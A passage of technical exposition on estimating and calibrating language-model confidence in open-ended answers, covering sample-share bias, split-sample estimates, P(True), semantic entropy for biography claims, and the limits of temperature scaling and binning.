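Using the largest share as the confidence biases it upward. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, 20 samples will rarely split evenly, and the larger share will average 0.59 instead of 0.50. Chance helps determine which class is largest, so that class's share tends to overstate its probability.

*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* proposes splitting the samples, using one part to select the answer and the other to measure its share. This keeps chance variation in the selection from inflating the measured share. But the selected answer can be the less likely one, which makes the average share too low. The table shows both effects for 20 samples and two possible answers.

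| True share of the more likely answer | Average confidence, same 20 samples | Average confidence, 10 to select and 10 to measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Splitting removes the bias at 0.50 but gives a worse estimate at 0.60. This is consistent with the framework's theory, under which, with 50 samples and nearly all the probability on two answers, the split estimate brings ECE closer to its true value only when the two answers' probabilities differ by less than about 0.09. Both biases approach zero as the number of samples grows.

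The experiments used five commercial models, 50 responses per question and three tests. GPT-5.4, one of the five models, grouped the answers by meaning. The split estimate is an average over random halves of the 50 responses. The table gives ECE on SimpleQA, with the models' stated confidence for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, same samples | ECE, split samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
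| GPT-5.4 | 0.336 | 0.515 | 0.198 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.482 | 0.203 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.609 | 0.377 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.229 | 0.606 | 0.365 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Large | 0.260 | 0.602 | 0.522 | 0.512 |

Estimating confidence from split samples gave a lower ECE than estimating it from the same samples in all 15 pairs of model and test. This doesn't show that the split estimate is more accurate, because lowering an overconfident model's confidence reduces its ECE whether or not the lower confidence is correct. The difference was also only 0.006 to 0.020, while ECE ranged from 0.17 to 0.69, so for these models the choice of estimator matters much less than their overconfidence.

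Split samples had the lowest ECE in 12 of the 15 pairs, and stated confidence had the lowest in the other three. The experimenters counted a response with no readable confidence as 100% confident, which may have raised the ECE of stated confidence. Agreement among samples can also overstate accuracy. On SimpleQA, Claude's most common answer had an average share of 0.835, but Claude's accuracy was only 0.482 because it often repeated the same wrong answer. Its stated confidence was closer to its accuracy.

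### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues found another way to measure a model's confidence in a free-form answer, without grouping answers by meaning. The model first writes an answer. They then show it the question and that answer in a second prompt, and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The confidence, called P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the letter A. This turns any open question into one with two options, even when its answers are hard to group, as with requests for a program.

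They tested P(True) on trivia, story completion, arithmetic, GSM8K and programming. Without solved examples in the prompt, it was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. With 20 solved examples, it was reasonably well calibrated. The examples improved calibration more than they helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

Models had more difficulty judging their own answers than answers written by people. Kadavath and colleagues suggest this may be because a model's samples lie close to its own boundary between plausible and implausible. In support of this, models of every size classified answers from smaller models more easily.

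Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them improved results on short answers but helped less with programs and worked solutions. Even so, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size.

P(True) and the share of an answer class estimate different things. In the earlier example about prime numbers, each right answer has a share of only 0.12, but a good P(True) would be close to 1. On questions with one right answer, grouping has done better at ranking. Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.698 for P(True). The gap may be smaller for current models, because P(True) seemed to improve with model size and the tested models had at most 70 billion parameters.

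Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. The labels came from 30 sampled answers per question. After training on TriviaQA, the largest model's predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poor on other tasks. On story completion, the Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. Adding three more tasks to the training, including story completion, lowered it to 0.108. Like a fitted temperature, this predictor depends on labelled questions similar to those it will be used on.

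### Long answers

Two biographies of the same person rarely mean exactly the same thing, so whole texts can't be grouped by meaning. Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't help much, because one version may describe the person's family and another her profession, which shows uncertainty about the order of topics rather than about the facts.

Farquhar and colleagues instead worked with separate claims. They asked GPT-4 for biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but were not widely covered online. Their procedure for each biography had four steps:

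1. Split the text into factual claims.
2. For each claim, have a language model write questions to which the claim would be an answer.
3. Sample three new answers to each question, and group them together with the original claim.
4. Compute the semantic entropy for each question and average it over the claim's questions.

The biographies contained 150 claims, which the researchers marked true or false by hand. Semantic entropy identified the false ones better than either asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true or using a version of P(True) adapted to paragraphs.

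This experiment measured only ranking. The same procedure could produce a confidence for each claim, but with four answers per question, the largest share can only be 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 1. The dataset is also too small to test calibration well. If 150 claims fall evenly into ten bins, a perfectly calibrated bin at confidence 0.8 has an expected gap of about 0.08 between confidence and accuracy by chance.

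### Cost, grouping errors and consistent mistakes

These confidences take a lot of computation because they require sampling. Testing one model in one style on 10,000 questions with 50 responses each takes 500,000 responses. Getting a confidence for a single answer takes perhaps 20. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples are often enough for ranking, but estimating a probability requires more precision. P(True) takes only one short extra run, or a few more if the prompt includes other samples.

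Grouping errors directly change the confidence. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about the launch of a television service, where some answers gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others only the year. Their method put these in separate classes and flagged the answer as unreliable. If 20 samples were divided equally between the two forms, the confidence would be 0.50 even though every sample was right. Merging answers that differ in meaning raises the confidence instead. Whether a date and a year count as the same answer depends on the question, so no general rule for grouping will always be correct. Grading mistakes add to the error, as they do with any measure of confidence.

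Consistent mistakes are harder to deal with, because agreement between samples isn't evidence from outside the model. If a model learned a common misconception, all 20 samples may repeat it, giving a confidence of 1 and a semantic entropy of zero. A few such cases are compatible with calibration, since a calibrated model is wrong on one in a hundred answers at confidence 0.99. Claude's results on SimpleQA show that consistent mistakes can be much more common than that.

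Temperature scaling can't correct these cases. If all 20 samples agree, the other classes have a share of zero, so the top share stays at 1 at every temperature. When the samples disagree, as in the Australian example with shares of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10, $T = 2$ lowers the top share to 0.50 and keeps the order of the classes. Histogram binning can lower a share of 1 if labelled questions are available. If unanimous answers are right 70% of the time on those questions, it replaces the 1 with 0.70. All unanimous answers then get the same confidence, so binning still can't identify the wrong ones.
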